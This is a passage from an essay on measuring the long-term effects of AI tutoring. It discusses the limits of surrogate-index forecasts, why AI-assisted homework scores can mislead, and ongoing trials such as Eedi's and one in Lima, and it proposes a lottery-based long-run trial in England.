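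The method did less well in a broader test. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023) applied it to nine long randomised trials in poorer countries, including trials of cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. It underestimated positive effects by 0.05 SD on average. An error of that size might not matter for a large effect, but it is about as big as what would remain of the tutor's 0.14 SD effect after a year.

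Forecasts can also be too high. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) explains that people who do well early often receive further help, so in older records the benefits of that help look like effects of the early success. The method also performed poorly for young children in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (2026), which used measures of development up to age two to predict a programme's effect on IQ at three. Of the methods compared, the simplest version of the surrogate index was furthest from the true result.

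#### Why AI-assisted scores break the link

Tutoring companies have plenty of early data in their usage logs, and *Predicting Long-Term Student Outcomes from Short-Term EdTech Log Data* (2024) explores using such logs to predict later results. But a formula based on older logs can mislead when a chatbot does some of the pupil's work. If 1 SD on homework used to predict 0.5 SD on the final exam, the formula would predict a 0.20 SD exam gain from a chatbot that raised homework scores by 0.40 SD. In the Chinese county, pupils who took up AI did better on homework and worse on exams, so the formula could predict a gain when the real effect is a loss.

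Athey and colleagues describe the same failure in advertising. Clicks predict purchases when advertisements are informative, but a clickbait advertisement gets clicks without purchases. Sigerson and colleagues add that a measure can stop working once people aim for it. If a company knows that visits on day seven predict loyalty, it can send everyone a reminder that day, and the visits will no longer predict loyalty well.

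The workshop's experts agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. In one set of 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is only mildly reassuring about tutors, since the experiments measured how customers used a service over a few months, not what they learned over years. The exceptions are also closer to the worry about AI tutors. When Facebook switched off some quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users, their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. A chatbot that gives pupils the answers might likewise be popular at first and serve them badly later.

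The experts also found that elaborate forecasts were seldom better than an early measurement of the same outcome. For tutoring, this suggests relying on unassisted tests of both taught material and a new unit, and ignoring any score that pupils earned with AI.

### Will the results arrive too late?

The design takes four years from first lesson to last test, and nobody will be using the same version of the tutor by then. Bellwether (2025), an American education consultancy, lists faster progress and more frequent updates among the ways generative AI differs from older classroom technology. Education Business' *AI tutoring tools to be trialled in secondary schools* (2026) reports that England plans to make AI tutoring tools available to schools by the end of 2027. If pupils started the study in January 2028, a year of tutoring and a three-year follow-up would finish in early 2032, about four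 years after that deadline.

Schools should not use three-year results to choose between products. A school buying a tutor in 2028 should look at unassisted tests from the past year. But a three-year trial also produces results at the end of the first school year, three months later and a year after that, and most of its cost comes before the three-year test.

Later results remain useful even after the tutor is discontinued. They can show whether pupils who did badly on the new unit in sixth grade went on to struggle in ninth, and so whether a one-day test can be used to predict such problems with future tutors. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that checking such a forecast requires at least a few long experiments, and that even a few are very valuable. Schools would also still need to know if a discontinued tutor had left their pupils less able to study alone.

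This defence has limits, because an early measure that predicted harm from text chatbots might not do so for a tutor that talks, watches the pupil work and starts the conversation itself. New long trials should therefore start every year or two, with new pupils and current software. Their early results would show whether the tutors had changed enough to make the older follow-ups irrelevant.

### Evaluations now under way

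| Evaluation | Size | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Eedi, UK | 1,200 pupils | One term in 2026 |
| Eedi, US | Two school districts | One year |
| J-PAL, Tennessee | 1,500 to 2,100 pupils | Separate trimesters |
| Lima, Peru | About 100 schools | March to December 2026 |
| Alpha1 AI, US | Not announced | 2025 to 2030 |

Eedi's British trial compares two AI tutors with human tutors and with ordinary on-screen help. According to Eedi's *Launched*, the AI tutor starts a conversation only after a pupil gets a question wrong. Pupils therefore don't have to decide to ask for help, whereas they did with Khanmigo for most of the Tennessee trial. The main outcome is an independent maths test at the end of term, and the registration lists no later test.

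The trial is also too small for a follow-up to measure lasting effects well. Eedi expects a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI tutors. With 375 pupils in each AI group and 225 getting on-screen help, the trial could reliably detect an AI tutor's benefit over on-screen help only if that benefit were about 0.17 SD or more. If 40% of a 0.17 SD benefit lasted, the effect would be 0.07 SD, which is far too small to detect reliably.

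Eedi's *Announcing the first US RCT of our constrained AI Tutor with Accelerate* (2026) describes a longer evaluation in American middle schools, which will also estimate the tutor's running costs. A year of treatment should give a better estimate of the initial effect, but it doesn't provide a follow-up after the treatment ends.

*The Personalization Trap*, a trial in Lima, asks in its subtitle whether AI tutoring builds "learners or dependence". It randomly assigns schools to three groups, and pupils use an AI maths tutor during normal lessons in school computer rooms. The pupils are in their last year of secondary school, so they will soon have to study or work without their teachers. Records of who enters university and who stays there could provide a long follow-up at little cost.

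Only Alpha1 AI, an education company, has announced a trial lasting several years. It says its five-year randomised trial will follow gains in computational thinking and other technical subjects that it has already seen in six states. The trial can measure whether gains persist only if some pupils stop using the tutor and the researchers keep testing them.

England has the best opportunity for a large long-run trial. Chantler-Hicks, in *Schools Week*, reports that the government expects AI tutoring to benefit up to 450,000 disadvantaged children a year, and that experts want more research. The design described here needs 12,600 pupils, less than 3% of that number. If the first schools can't offer the tools to everyone at once, a lottery among their pupils would allocate places fairly and create a control group. The government would have to set up the lottery before the tools reach schools,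 because it can't recreate an untreated group afterwards.
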